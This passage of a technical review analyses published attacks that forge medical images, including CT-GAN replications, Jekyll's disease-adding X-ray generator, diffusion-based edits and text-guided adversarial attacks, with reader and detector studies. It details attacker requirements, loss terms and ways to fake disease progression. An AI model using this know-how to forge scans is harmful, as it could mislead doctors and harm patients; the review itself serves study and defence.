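*M3Dsynth* is the closest thing to a replication. Zingarini and colleagues used three generators to alter scans from a collection of 1,018 scans from 1,010 patients. All three used the CT-GAN arrangement of a 32 mm cube with a 16 mm gap. The researchers produced 8,577 altered scans, 6,238 with a large nodule added and 2,339 with one removed. In most cases they enlarged an existing small nodule or shrank a large one to under 8 mm, because this is less conspicuous than making a nodule appear or vanish.

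The first generator was the CT-GAN network and the second a three-dimensional CycleGAN. The third was a diffusion model that took the blanked cube as an extra input and removed noise from the gap in 2,000 steps. CycleGAN worked here after failing for Mirsky and colleagues, but it had an easier task. It translated between blanked cubes and complete ones, which amounts to in-painting, whereas the earlier attempt translated directly between benign and malignant tissue. Zingarini and colleagues did not compare how realistic the three sets of results were.

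To test the scans, Zingarini and colleagues ran the classification stage of a computer-aided diagnosis tool at the altered spot. Before the changes, malignant nodules tended to score higher than benign ones, with some overlap. Afterwards the order was reversed, and the shrunken nodules scored as benign ones had before. This extends the finding from 70 altered scans to thousands and from one generator to three, but the test was narrower in other ways. No radiologists took part, and the results show the distribution of scores but not how many diagnoses changed. The researchers also gave the classifier each nodule's location, so they did not test whether the tool's detection stage would find it. They note that a real diagnosis depends on all the nodules in a scan.

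Most later papers that use this material are about defences. *M3Dsynth* is mainly a training set for detectors of altered scans, and *MITS-GAN* (2024) tests its protection against CT-GAN attacks on the same 888 scans.

Research on generating three-dimensional scans has moved almost entirely to diffusion models, according to *Auditing Sybil* (2026). The purpose is usually to supply training data, but the results indicate what an attacker could now use. *Lung-DDPM+* (2025) describes a model that generates a chest scan from a map of the lungs and the desired nodules. In three example cases, it produced nodules with clear boundaries, while its predecessor left noise and artefacts and a competing model failed to produce a meaningful nodule. Its test with human readers used 61 real and 61 synthetic scans, shown as animations of only the slices that contained a nodule, so the readers had less information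 than CT-GAN's radiologists did.

In *Controllable Lung Nodule Synthesis via Histogram-Regularized Latent Diffusion Models* (2026), a radiologist tried to tell 50 real nodules from 50 synthetic ones, first in cropped images and then within the full lung. In the cropped images, the radiologist correctly identified 36 of the real nodules and 30 of the synthetic ones. With the full lung visible, the radiologist correctly identified 28 of each, or 56%, which is close to guessing.

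Seeing the surroundings did not help the radiologist spot fakes. This suggests that the model had placed its nodules plausibly, since a badly placed nodule or a visible boundary should give a fake away. The apparent decline from 66% to 56% correct could easily be chance, and with a single radiologist the result may depend as much on the reader as on the images. This radiologist was also looking for fakes. None of these later studies repeats the more informative part of the CT-GAN trial, in which radiologists made diagnoses without suspecting tampering.

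*Auditing Sybil* also removes nodules from CT scans and inserts them, but does so to find out what a model's predictions depend on. The model, Sybil, predicts a patient's risk of lung cancer from a CT scan. The mammogram studies lacked this kind of check. However, traces that the generator leaves while drawing a nodule could also affect the predicted risk.

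## Disease added to a patient's X-ray or retinal photograph

A lung nodule fits inside a small cube, so CT-GAN can leave the rest of the scan unchanged, but many diseases affect a larger area. Cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) changes the heart's outline and the space left for the lungs. Diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the blood vessels of the retina, can leave spots all over the back of the eye. *Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) attacks such images by redrawing them entirely. Its generator takes one image of a healthy patient and produces a version that shows a disease of the attacker's choice, while keeping the ribs, lungs or blood vessels that identify the patient. *Leveraging Vision Attention Transformers for Detection of Artificially Synthesized Dermoscopic Lesion Deepfakes* describes Jekyll as the first attack to do this with X-rays and retinal photographs.

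In-painting requires the attacker to choose a medically plausible spot and a disease that fits inside it. Jekyll requires neither, because its generator uses examples to learn where a disease usually appears. But the generator may change any part of the image, and on the X-rays it blurred the watermark in the corner. Mangaokar and colleagues suggest extending the method to CT by translating a slice from the middle of the scan, but the disease would then be missing from the slices on either side.

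### What the attacker needs

The attacker in *Jekyll* can replace an image in the hospital's system but knows nothing about the doctor or model that will read it, and cannot try out images on the model. The attacker has only one image of the patient, from the current visit. The rest of the attacker's data comes from public collections, which must include disease labels and anonymous patient numbers but need not include outlines of the diseased areas.

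For X-rays, Mangaokar and colleagues used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. They built the attack with images from 24,000 of these patients and tested it on images from the other 6,805. They trained the cardiomegaly attack on 35,352 healthy X-rays and only 1,349 diseased ones. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, they had 4,977 diseased X-rays. (The paper's table swaps the "disease" and "non-disease" columns.) They trained the retinal attack on 32,728 healthy photographs and 982 of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. All images measured 256 by 256 pixels, and training one generator took about 17 hours on a single graphics card.

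### The four terms of the loss

Jekyll extends CycleGAN, so it trains one generator $G$ from healthy to diseased and another, $H$, in the opposite direction. $H$ could be used to hide a disease, but Mangaokar and colleagues report no test of that. The loss is a weighted sum:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{real}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{disease}} + \lambda_3 L_{\text{identity}} + \lambda_4 L_{\text{cycle}}$$

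The realism term for the generator $G$ is $(D(G(x)) - 1)^2$, where $D$ is a discriminator that gives real diseased images scores near 1. The term is small when $D$ also gives the altered image $G(x)$ a score near 1. Without this term, $G$ could produce an image that gets a high disease score from a classifier but that no doctor would accept as an X-ray.

The signs of disease can be so subtle that the generator does almost as well by copying its input as by adding them. The realism term should in theory be enough to prevent this, since $D$ compares the output with diseased images. The discriminator's design may make copying a worse problem for cardiomegaly. It scores overlapping patches of 70 by 70 pixels, about a quarter of the image's width, whereas an enlarged heart takes up more than half the width of the chest. No patch contains the whole heart, so $D$ cannot easily detect that it is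 too large.

The second term therefore brings in a disease classifier $S$ that the attacker has trained on public images:

$$L_{\text{disease}} = -\mathbb{E}_x \ln S(G(x))$$

Here $S(G(x))$ is the classifier's probability that the altered image shows the chosen disease. This term is like AdvGAN's $L_{\text{adv}}$, but uses the attacker's own classifier instead of the victim model.

A term like this rewards anything that the classifier treats as evidence of disease. *CheXplaining in Style* (Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues, 2022) used a conditional GAN to identify which features a chest X-ray classifier relies on. The generator changed the classifier's prediction for 95% of the images in the cardiomegaly test and 91% in the effusion test. Radiologists found most of the main signs of each disease in the altered images. But one of the edits for cardiomegaly also added a pacemaker, because people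 with heart disease often have one. In an attack, a pacemaker that the patient never received would reveal the fraud.

The identity term uses a network that the attacker has trained to recognise patients. One image of the victim is too little to teach the network who the victim is. The attacker instead takes the values $\phi$ from one of its inner layers, which describe anatomy in general, and compares them before and after the change:

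$$L_{\text{identity}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(G(x)) \rVert_1 + \lVert \phi(H(G(x))) - \phi(G(x)) \rVert_1\big]$$

The consistency term, $L_{\text{cycle}}$, is CycleGAN's round-trip penalty, which compares an image only with its reconstruction. $G$ could therefore visibly alter a rib but leave faint traces that let $H$ restore it. This is one reason to compare identity directly.

Mangaokar and colleagues removed the disease term and the identity term one at a time, and also tried three other designs. The first figure in each cell below is the share of altered images that a separate classifier classified as diseased, and the second is the share that a recognition network matched to the right patient.

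| | Cardiomegaly | Effusion | Proliferative retinopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 82.8% / 95.2% | 95.7% / 94.4% | 100% / 88.4% |
| No disease term | 49.4% / 94.6% | 55.2% / 97.1% | 89.3% / 93.8% |
| No identity term | 75.7% / 86.7% | 97.5% / 91.4% | 99.8% / 82.2% |
| Neither (plain CycleGAN) | 45.2% / 94.2% | 44.2% / 96.9% | 96.7% / 85.0% |
| Pix2pix on random pairs | 62.2% / 0.3% | 97.6% / 0.08% | 100% / 0.1% |
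| IPCGAN | 36.1% / 99.3% | 64.3% / 99.3% | 2.4% / 98.5% |
| StarGAN | 74.6% / 79.8% | 70.0% / 90.8% | 87.9% / 93.1% |

The disease term made a large difference for the two chest diseases but little for retinopathy. One explanation is that retinopathy's spots are small enough to fit in a single discriminator patch, though this fits effusion less well, since a pool of fluid at the base of a lung can also fit in a patch. The disease term also had a larger weight in the loss for the cardiomegaly attack (50) than for the proliferative retinopathy attack (10). Removing the identity term lowered the share of correctly matched patients by 3 to 8.5 percentage points and left the images blurred and noisy.

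No experiment removed only the consistency term. The closest comparison is with IPCGAN, which was designed to age faces in photographs and has an identity term but no round trip. It preserved identity almost perfectly but often failed to add the disease. Mangaokar and colleagues had to give its identity term a high weight to get usable pictures, and raising the disease term's weight spoiled the pictures again. The round trip may therefore matter mainly because it keeps the picture stable enough for the other terms to work, though IPCGAN differs from Jekyll in other ways.

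Mangaokar and colleagues had no paired images to train pix2pix on, so they used random pairs of healthy and diseased patients. The resulting images showed convincing disease but lost the patient's identity in over 99% of cases. A high rate of disease is therefore easy to achieve if the attacker doesn't need the image to match the patient. StarGAN, which uses one generator to translate images in both directions, came closer to Jekyll's results but was less reliable at adding disease.

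### Were the test classifiers independent?

Mangaokar and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained on images from patients whose data the attack had not used. They also discarded any healthy image that these classifiers got wrong before the attack, so every "diseased" result afterwards was a changed prediction. That left 6,235 images for cardiomegaly, 6,883 for effusion and 703 for proliferative retinopathy.

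In other respects the test was less independent than the threat model implies. The attacker supposedly knows nothing about the victim model, but the attack and test classifiers were both DenseNet-121 models trained in the same way on the same two public collections. The separation of patients is also slightly uncertain for the retinal images. Mangaokar and colleagues say the collection has photographs of both eyes of 88,702 patients, while *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) gives 88,702 as the number of photographs. If the smaller count is right, some patients may have had one eye in each half of the data.

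Similarity between the classifiers matters because noise-like changes transfer well between similar models. Bortsova and colleagues measured this on the same X-ray and retinal collections, using networks that were first trained on ordinary photographs. When they computed noise on one network and tested it on another with the same architecture, the AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.00 for retinal photographs and from 0.78 to 0.31 for X-rays. With a different architecture, it fell to 0.24 and 0.50. The noise also transferred less well when the two networks had been trained on different images, as Jekyll's had. But some of Jekyll's success could still come from a faint pattern that raised the score of the attacker's classifier and, because the two classifiers are similar, the score of the test classifier.

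This is an unlikely explanation for retinopathy, because plain CycleGAN reached 96.7% without any classifier in its training. It is more of a concern for the chest X-rays, where the disease term raised the success rate by 33 points for cardiomegaly and 40 for effusion. Mangaokar and colleagues point to heat maps in which the most influential regions of the test image lay over the heart in both real and fake cases of cardiomegaly. That is weak evidence, since a noise pattern could also lie over the heart. Their study with doctors is a better check, but it covered only cardiomegaly.

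The test classifiers were also far from perfect. The one for effusion correctly classified 80.7% of a test set with equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, yet it labelled 95.7% of the fakes as diseased. Either it detects real effusions less often than fake ones, or it wrongly labels about a third of healthy patients as diseased.

These experiments support the claim that an attacker can succeed without querying the victim model or knowing its parameters. They do not show how well Jekyll would work against a model of another design or one trained on another hospital's images.

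### Still the same patient?

Checking a new image against the patient's earlier ones, as Finlayson and colleagues suggested, works well for chest X-rays. In *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect whether two chest X-rays show the same person, using the same image collection as Mangaokar and colleagues. It recognised 92.9% of matching pairs and wrongly matched only 1.8% of pairs from different people. It relied mostly on the shape of the lungs and ribs, and new signs of disease in the later image hardly affected its recognition of a patient. A hospital could therefore use such a check on sick patients without rejecting many of their genuine images, and a fake would have to preserve the patient's anatomy to pass.

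In Jekyll's identity test, a recognition network matched 95.2% and 94.4% of the altered X-rays to the right patient, but the test was easier than the one a hospital would use because the network had been trained on other images of the same patients. Its training set probably also included some of the X-rays that were later altered, since its test set contained only 4,108 images, fewer than the 6,235 in the cardiomegaly attack.

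The problem is more serious for retinal photographs. The collection has only two photographs per patient, one of each eye, so Mangaokar and colleagues made blurred and rotated copies until they had 14 images of each patient for training and testing. The network could have reached its 99.9% accuracy by recognising copies of photographs it had been trained on. The 88.4% result for proliferative retinopathy shows that the altered image still resembled its source, but a hospital would compare it with a photograph from another day.

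A second test compared maps of the blood vessels before and after the attack. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the maps scored 0.71 for proliferative retinopathy and 0.89 for severe retinopathy, a less advanced stage. Mangaokar and colleagues attribute the lower score to swollen and leaking vessels, which the disease can cause. They also suspect that disease itself explains many of the failures to preserve identity, since fluid can hide part of the rib cage in an X-ray and spots can cover the vessels in a retinal photograph.

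### Making the disease progress

A patient with a serious diagnosis will return for another scan, and a doctor may become suspicious if the disease has vanished or has advanced impossibly fast. Mangaokar and colleagues propose two ways for an attacker to imitate gradual progression.

If a public collection labels the stages of a disease, the attacker can train a separate generator for each stage. Researchers did this for severe and proliferative retinopathy. The test classifiers classified 99.6% of the generated images of severe retinopathy as diseased, and the recognition network matched 97.5% to the right patient. But each classifier only distinguished healthy eyes from one stage of the disease, so the results do not show that the two generators produced clearly different stages.

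Where no such labels exist, the attacker can blend the healthy image $x$ with the diseased version $G(x)$:

$$x_\alpha = \alpha\, G(x) + (1 - \alpha)\, x$$

Mangaokar and colleagues used values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for $\alpha$ to imitate a growing heart. The test classifier's probability of cardiomegaly rose with $\alpha$, and a doctor who looked at several examples found them plausible. Blending works because the two images line up exactly, but it does not move the edge of the heart. Suppose a point just outside the real heart has a brightness of 0.2, which rises to 0.8 when the enlarged heart covers it. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the point has a brightness of 0.5 and belongs to a grey fringe around the heart, whereas a moderately enlarged heart would have a sharp edge.

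A patient's next visit also produces a new X-ray, in which the patient's posture and breath differ. The attacker would have to alter that image so that the fake heart looked like a later state of the fake heart in the earlier X-ray. *Jekyll* shows several stages made from one image, which doesn't test whether an attacker could match fakes across separate X-rays.

Later work on simulated progression avoids the blending problem. In *PIE* (Liang, Cao and colleagues, 2023), a diffusion model redraws the image in repeated small steps, following a text description of the disease, and a mask limits changes outside the affected region. The method is meant for medical research and teaching. For ten patients with fluid in the lungs, the researchers simulated the disease's course from the first day's X-ray and compared it with the real course. A classifier's confidence that the disease was present differed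 between the two by an average of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Liang and colleagues also surveyed 35 physicians and radiologists, who judged that the simulated progressions matched their expectations 76.2% of the time. The doctors detected 66% of the diseases in generated X-rays but only 42% in real ones, though a slightly larger share of their positive answers was wrong for the generated images. Liang and colleagues suggest that repeated editing makes the signs of disease more obvious. A similar effect in Jekyll might explain why its fake effusions misled the classifier so well.

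General-purpose tools can now produce similar images. *AI deepfake* (Taloni, Taloni and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o produced near-authentic retinal photographs. *MedForge* (2026) used text-guided image editors to add pleural effusions to scans for research on detecting fakes.

### What doctors saw

The three hospital doctors in the *Jekyll* study were residents in internal or general medicine, not radiologists, but all had experience of reading chest X-rays. Each checked 150 X-rays for cardiomegaly. Fifty were healthy, fifty showed real cardiomegaly and fifty were fakes made from healthy patients' images. The doctors did not know that some of the X-rays were fake.

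They saw cardiomegaly in about 8% of readings of healthy X-rays, 82% of readings of real cases and 79% of readings of fakes. (These averages follow from the published votes and error rates.) By majority vote, they found the disease in 44 of the 50 real cases and 40 of the 50 fakes. Mangaokar and colleagues report no significant difference between those two numbers (p = 0.41), but with so few images, the true majority-vote detection rate could be as much as 22 percentage points lower for fakes than for real cases.

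The comparison with healthy X-rays is more informative. The fakes started out healthy, so the rise from 8% to 79% in the share that doctors judged diseased means that Jekyll had visibly changed the medical content. Invisible noise is also a poor explanation for the classifier's response. The researchers had chosen both the fakes and the real cases from images that the test classifier gave a disease probability above 0.8. If noise had produced many of the fakes' scores, the doctors would have seen disease in far fewer of the fakes than of the real cases. This selection also left out Jekyll's less successful images, so the 79% does not apply to its output as a whole.

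In a second task, the doctors tried to distinguish 50 real cases of cardiomegaly from 50 fake ones. They were right 48%, 48% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They rarely answered "fake". Judging by their error rates, they gave that answer for between 10% and 26% of the fake images and between 14% and 18% of the real ones.

The doctors did worse than the Pittsburgh radiologists did with mammograms, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The small images hid fine detail, and the researchers had sharpened the blurred watermarks so that the doctors would judge only the anatomy. An attacker could apply the same automatic correction, but the generator's output was not ready to use without it.

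No eye specialist assessed the retinal images, because the researchers had difficulty recruiting one with enough experience. This leaves an important doubt about the perfect success rate for proliferative retinopathy. The sign they describe in the fakes, pale "cotton wool" spots, also occurs at earlier stages, whereas doctors diagnose the proliferative stage by its abnormal new blood vessels. The classifier may have classified images as proliferative that an ophthalmologist would assign to a different stage of the disease or find unconvincing.

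### Two ways of detecting the fakes

Mangaokar and colleagues tested two detectors, one trained only on real images and the other on both real images and Jekyll's fakes. The first checks for unusual relations between colours, which GAN training does not specifically control, so it can be used on retinal photographs but not on greyscale X-rays. Trained on 232 real photographs of proliferative retinopathy, it correctly classified 60.1% of a test set of 700 real and 703 fake ones.

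According to the published figures, the detector caught 77% of the fakes, and 29% of its alarms were correct. These two figures must have been swapped, because they would imply over 1,300 false alarms from 700 real photographs. Switching them back makes them consistent with the overall accuracy, and means that the detector missed 71% of the fakes.

The second detector, MesoNet, comes from research on forged faces in video. It classified 99.4% of the X-rays and 98.1% of the retinal photographs correctly, even though the doctors could not tell the real X-rays from the generated ones. Jekyll must leave consistent traces that people don't notice, and a disease classifier might respond to them too. MesoNet's accuracy fell to 56.8% on X-rays and 83.4% on retinal photographs when the generator was modified.

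## X-rays generated from a text description

Mangaokar and colleagues needed thousands of labelled images and about 17 hours of training for each disease they added to an X-ray. Today anyone can describe a diseased chest to a general image generator such as ChatGPT and get an X-ray back. Researchers now use diffusion models for much of what they used to do with conditional GANs, and the condition is usually a phrase such as "large pleural effusion on the left".

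### Removing noise step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. Stable Diffusion, the basis of several medical models, first compresses each image. Its encoder turns a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid $z_0$ of 64 by 64 points with four values each, which is 48 times fewer numbers than in the original. A decoder turns such a grid back into an image. A separate text encoder converts the description into numbers, which serve as the condition $c$.

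Each training example starts with a random step $t$ and random noise $\epsilon$, which the training program mixes into the grid:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\, \epsilon$$

The value $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so later steps contain less of the picture and more noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives the noisy grid, the step number and the condition, and estimates the noise. Training reduces its average squared error:

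$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c) \rVert_2^2$$

The description helps the network with this task. A white haze at the base of a lung could be noise or fluid, but it is more likely to be fluid if the description includes "pleural effusion". The network therefore learns to associate those words with how the condition looks in an X-ray.

An estimate of the noise, $\hat\epsilon$, also gives an estimate of the clean grid:

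$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1 - \alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Suppose one value in the grid is 0.8, the noise is 0.5 and $\alpha_t$ is 0.64. The noisy value is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.94$. If the network estimates the noise correctly, the formula returns 0.8. If a different description leads it to estimate 0.4 instead, the formula returns 0.875, and the picture changes. At an earlier step, with $\alpha_t = 0.96$, the same difference in the estimate would change the value by only 0.02.

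To make a new X-ray, the model starts from pure noise. It estimates the finished image, removes a little of the noise and repeats, because a single estimate would be blurry. The outline of the chest appears first and the fine texture last. To edit an existing X-ray, the user adds enough noise to obscure it only partly, and the model removes that noise guided by a new description. Adding more noise makes it easier for the model to draw a disease, but also makes it more likely that the patient's anatomy will be lost.

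### Diffusion models compared with GANs

Diffusion models are easier to train than GANs because the network has a fixed target, the noise the program added, whereas a GAN's generator and discriminator keep changing each other's task. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* lists unstable training, limited variety and image artefacts as weaknesses of GANs.

Compression makes it practical to generate larger images. GANs can also produce large images, but Jekyll worked at 256 by 256 pixels. But with compression, the decoder has to fill in the finest detail, which can include the thin line of a pneumothorax.

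GANs generate images faster than diffusion models. A GAN's generator needs one pass, while the diffusion model that Zingarini and colleagues used on CT scans needed 2,000 steps. The difference hardly matters to someone who has plenty of time to alter a single X-ray, but it could matter if the scan has to be altered while it is being sent to the radiologist.

The largest difference is the skill required. A user of a commercial generator needs no training data, graphics card or knowledge of machine learning. But the user has less control, being unable to pass a classifier's gradient back through a model running on another company's computers. General models may also lack medical vocabulary. Medghalchi found that "benign" was missing from the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

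### What the 41% counts

In *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging* (*Radiology*, March 2026), Tordjman, Yuce and colleagues showed 264 X-rays, half of them fake, to 17 radiologists from 12 centres in six countries. One set contained 77 real X-rays of various body parts and 77 generated by ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. The other contained 55 real chest X-rays and 55 from RoentGen, an open-source diffusion model from Stanford that generates chest X-rays from text.

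In the first phase, the radiologists rated the quality of the ChatGPT set and gave diagnoses without knowing the study's purpose. The researchers then asked whether the radiologists had noticed anything unusual. RSNA's press release *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) said that "only 41% spontaneously identified AI-generated images", which could mean 41% of the readers or of the images. The Reuters story *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*, published in The Straits Times, used almost the same words and added that accuracy "rose to 75 per cent" after a warning, as if both figures measured the same thing.

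The 41% is the share of radiologists, seven of 17, who said that the set contained AI-generated X-rays, according to the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. Hall (2026), in *Can Radiologists Identify Fake Radiographs Created with AI?*, and Association of Health Care Journalists' *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (2026) give the same count. The figure doesn't measure how many fakes each of the seven noticed. With only 17 readers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 64%. Half the images were fake, so the other ten radiologists looked at 77 fakes without reporting any.

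Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists classified 75% of the ChatGPT set correctly (95% confidence interval 68% to 81%) and 70% of the RoentGen set (62% to 78%). Individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92%. The press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of individual scores on the RoentGen set, but those figures are probably the confidence interval.

Tordjman told Hall that one in five of the generated X-rays escaped detection. If that refers to the ChatGPT set, the radiologists' average accuracy of 75% implies that they called about 30% of the real X-rays fake. Years of experience made no difference, but specialists in bones and joints did better. Typical signs of a fake were overly smooth bones, uniform noise and too much symmetry between left and right.

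The researchers gave the same task to four multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. On the ChatGPT set, GPT-4o scored 85.1%, GPT-5 82.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 59.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56.5%, against 50% for guessing. GPT-4o may have done well partly because it had generated those images, since its score fell to 75.5% on images from RoentGen.

The study measures how well people and models recognise fake X-rays, which is only one part of an attack. The models were not asked to diagnose disease, so their errors are not evidence that a fake would mislead a diagnostic model. The fakes were also generated from text alone and did not show a real patient. Someone could use such an image to support an invented injury claim, but it would not match a particular patient's earlier X-rays.

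### An earlier test with a GAN

In *Evaluating diagnostic content of AI-generated chest radiography* (2023), Myong, Yoon and colleagues tested radiologists on recognising generated images and on diagnosis. They trained StarGAN v2, a later version of the network that Mangaokar and colleagues compared with Jekyll, to add an enlarged heart, a pleural effusion or a lung mass to normal chest X-rays. Training took 141 hours. Five radiologists from three hospitals then judged 55 generated and 48 real images.

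The five radiologists were right 66.2% of the time. Their individual scores show that they caught the fakes in 159 of 275 readings, or 57.8%. The abstract gives 53.5% (147 readings), which would be no better than guessing, but this figure appears to be wrong. The results section gives 57.8% but repeats the count of 147. The individual scores also imply that the radiologists called about 24% of the real images fake, so they were more than twice as likely to answer "fake" for a generated image as for a real one, which is clearly better than guessing.

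The radiologists also sorted 103 real and 103 generated X-rays into four groups. The table shows how often they chose the right one.

| | Real X-rays | Generated X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 48.3% | 83.5% |
| Pleural effusion | 61.3% | 80.8% |
| Lung mass | 38.5% | 25.3% |
| No finding | 88.7% | 81.9% |
| Average | 58.6% | 73.7% |

Radiologists diagnosed the two larger abnormalities more easily from the fakes than from real X-rays, perhaps because the generator drew unusually obvious cases, as the diffusion model in *PIE* seemed to. The generator was much worse at lung masses, which the radiologists recognised in only a quarter of the readings. A doctor would therefore probably accept the false diagnosis for a large abnormality but often miss a generated mass. *Myong and colleagues* did not test whether a classifier trained only on real X-rays would accept the fakes, or whether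 the altered X-rays still matched the original patients.

Myong and colleagues cropped their images to the lungs and shrank them to 256 by 256 pixels, which hides many mistakes, so the 66% and 75% don't show that GAN images are harder to recognise than ChatGPT's. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes another test, which used images from a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on medical scans. EMJ's *AI Images Challenge Radiology Detection Skills*, apparently about the same test, adds that fake CT and MRI images were harder to recognise than fake X-rays or ultrasound images.

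### Starting from a real X-ray

A general image generator can also take an X-ray as part of its input. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this with generation from text alone, using one image model from OpenAI and one from Google. For each of 320 real reports of an enlarged heart, pneumothorax, pleural effusion or pneumonia, each model generated one X-ray from the text of the findings and another from that text plus a normal X-ray of someone else of the same sex and similar age.

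Four radiologists judged the 1,280 fakes mixed with 320 real X-rays. They caught 56.1% of the fakes made from text alone but only 34.0% of those that started from a real X-ray. They recognised 92.4% of the real images, so they were not answering at random. Fakes showing pneumothorax were the easiest to spot, perhaps because the models drew the fine line at the edge of the lung poorly.

Half the images in the *Radiology* study were fake, so its results can be compared with these by averaging the shares of real and fake images that readers recognised. This average accuracy was 75% for GPT-4o's images, and for OpenAI's newer model it was 71% with text alone and 61% with a starting X-ray. The readers and images differed between the studies, but adding a starting X-ray seems to have lowered accuracy more than using the newer model did.

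Wang and colleagues then took the fakes each radiologist had missed, using only those made from a starting X-ray, and showed each one again beside a real X-ray with the same disease. The radiologists picked out the fake 79.1% of the time for OpenAI's model and 84.4% for Google's. They knew that one of the two was fake, and a radiologist at work would rarely have such a pair. The researchers told the radiologists which disease each image was meant to show, but did not check whether it did. They also did not test whether a recognition network would match the altered X-ray to the person in the original.

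*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on whether the requested disease appears in the image. Its tool adds a disease to a real X-ray by combining RoentGen with an existing image-editing method, without training either further. A radiologist and a radiology resident each rated 400 edited images. About 93% looked realistic. The requested disease was visible in 89% to 99% of the images for six diseases, including pneumonia and pleural effusion, but in only 76% for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules.

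The edits were less precise than these figures suggest. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for most of the other diseases, and in 92% of those with added pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). An enlarged heart is medically plausible alongside oedema because heart failure often causes both. Tests of whether the rest of the patient's anatomy stayed the same gave mixed results. By one image measure, the edited X-rays were closer to the originals than the same patients' real later X-rays were, but by another they were further away.

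Cooke and colleagues also gave the edited X-rays to existing diagnostic models and found that adding one disease raised the scores for others. In Ark+, a large chest X-ray model, an added lung mass raised the scores for all the tested diseases by 20 to 58 percentile points. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut to predicting another. Some of the rise could be correct, because the generator sometimes added a second disease. They were testing the models' reasoning rather than attacking them, and they report changes in score, not the share of diagnoses that changed. The experiment still shows that an edit can strongly affect a diagnostic model's output even when the model wasn't used to make the edit.

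### Attacks that search for a misleading text

An attacker with access to a classifier can search automatically for the text condition. Medghalchi's Prompt2Perturb and *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* both do this. They compress the patient's scan, add noise, remove it in a single step and give the result to the classifier. The classifier's gradient then passes back through the diffusion model and is used to adjust only the text encoder. After many repetitions, the condition no longer corresponds to anything a person would write.

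Medghalchi's attack uses only the first 50 noise steps, where changing the estimate alters the image very little, and repeats the search up to 500 times per image. Medghalchi tested it on three classifier designs and three breast ultrasound datasets of 780, 1,875 and 163 images, and reports that the altered images scored better than those from earlier attacks on two measures of image quality. However, the published algorithm keeps the version closest to the original image without checking that it fools the classifier.

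The chest X-ray attack selects only from versions that succeed. Its results for atelectasis are AUCs:

| | DenseNet | ResNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original X-rays | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| After PGD | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| After the text-guided attack | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

When the classifiers had to recognise many diseases at once, the text-guided attack lowered the AUC from 0.78–0.83 to 0.44–0.49. If the attack had pushed every score in the atelectasis test to the wrong side of 0.5, all the diseased X-rays would have scored below all the healthy ones and the AUC would have been 0. The attack must therefore have failed on many images, especially against ResNet.

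Its advantage over PGD is also doubtful. Finlayson and colleagues reduced the AUC to 0.000 with white-box PGD, but in this study PGD barely affected two of the three classifiers, probably because the researchers ran a weak version of it. They also tested the attack only on classifiers whose parameters it had used, so there is no evidence that it transfers to others.

An assessment by only one clinician partly addresses the earlier concern that the generator might have drawn a different disease. In the atelectasis test, the clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the altered images, so most of the changes were noise-like even though a text-conditioned model had made them. In the test with many diseases, the figure was only 73.8%. The visible content had changed in the remaining quarter or so, and the classifier's changed output may have been correct for those images.

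*CoRPA* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately changes the content and needs no access to the classifier. It converts a patient's radiology report into a list of findings, changes the list at random in four ways and writes a new report for each. A version of Stable Diffusion trained on chest X-rays then generates an image from each report. A test set of 3,590 X-rays yielded 14,360 images. Because the whole image is generated rather than edited from the patient's X-ray, comparing the ribs and lungs with an earlier scan could expose the fake.

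## When a conditional generator is the better attack, and when it is not

Conditional generators and gradient attacks can both make a diagnostic model give a wrong answer, but they require different things of the attacker. The published generator attacks also differ from one another.

| Attack | Condition | Use of the victim model | Visible change | Who misread the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | source image | parameters, or scores to train a copy | no | classifiers of digits and photographs |
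| Song and colleagues' search | class label | gradients | yes, a new picture | classifiers of digits and faces |
| Chen and colleagues' organ deformation | CT slice | gradients | slight | one segmentation network |
| Pittsburgh mammograms | mammogram | parameters, to start the discriminator | yes | one classifier; radiologists missed many fakes |
| Zurich mammograms | mammogram | none | yes | radiologists, in part; no model tested |
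| CT-GAN | surroundings of a gap | none | yes | one lung cancer model and three radiologists |
| Jekyll | X-ray or retinal photograph | none, but a similar classifier | yes | classifiers; three doctors for enlarged hearts |
| Text-guided X-ray attack | X-ray and a text | gradients | mostly no | three classifiers, in part |
| RoentMod | X-ray and a text | none | yes | several diagnostic models, whose scores rose |
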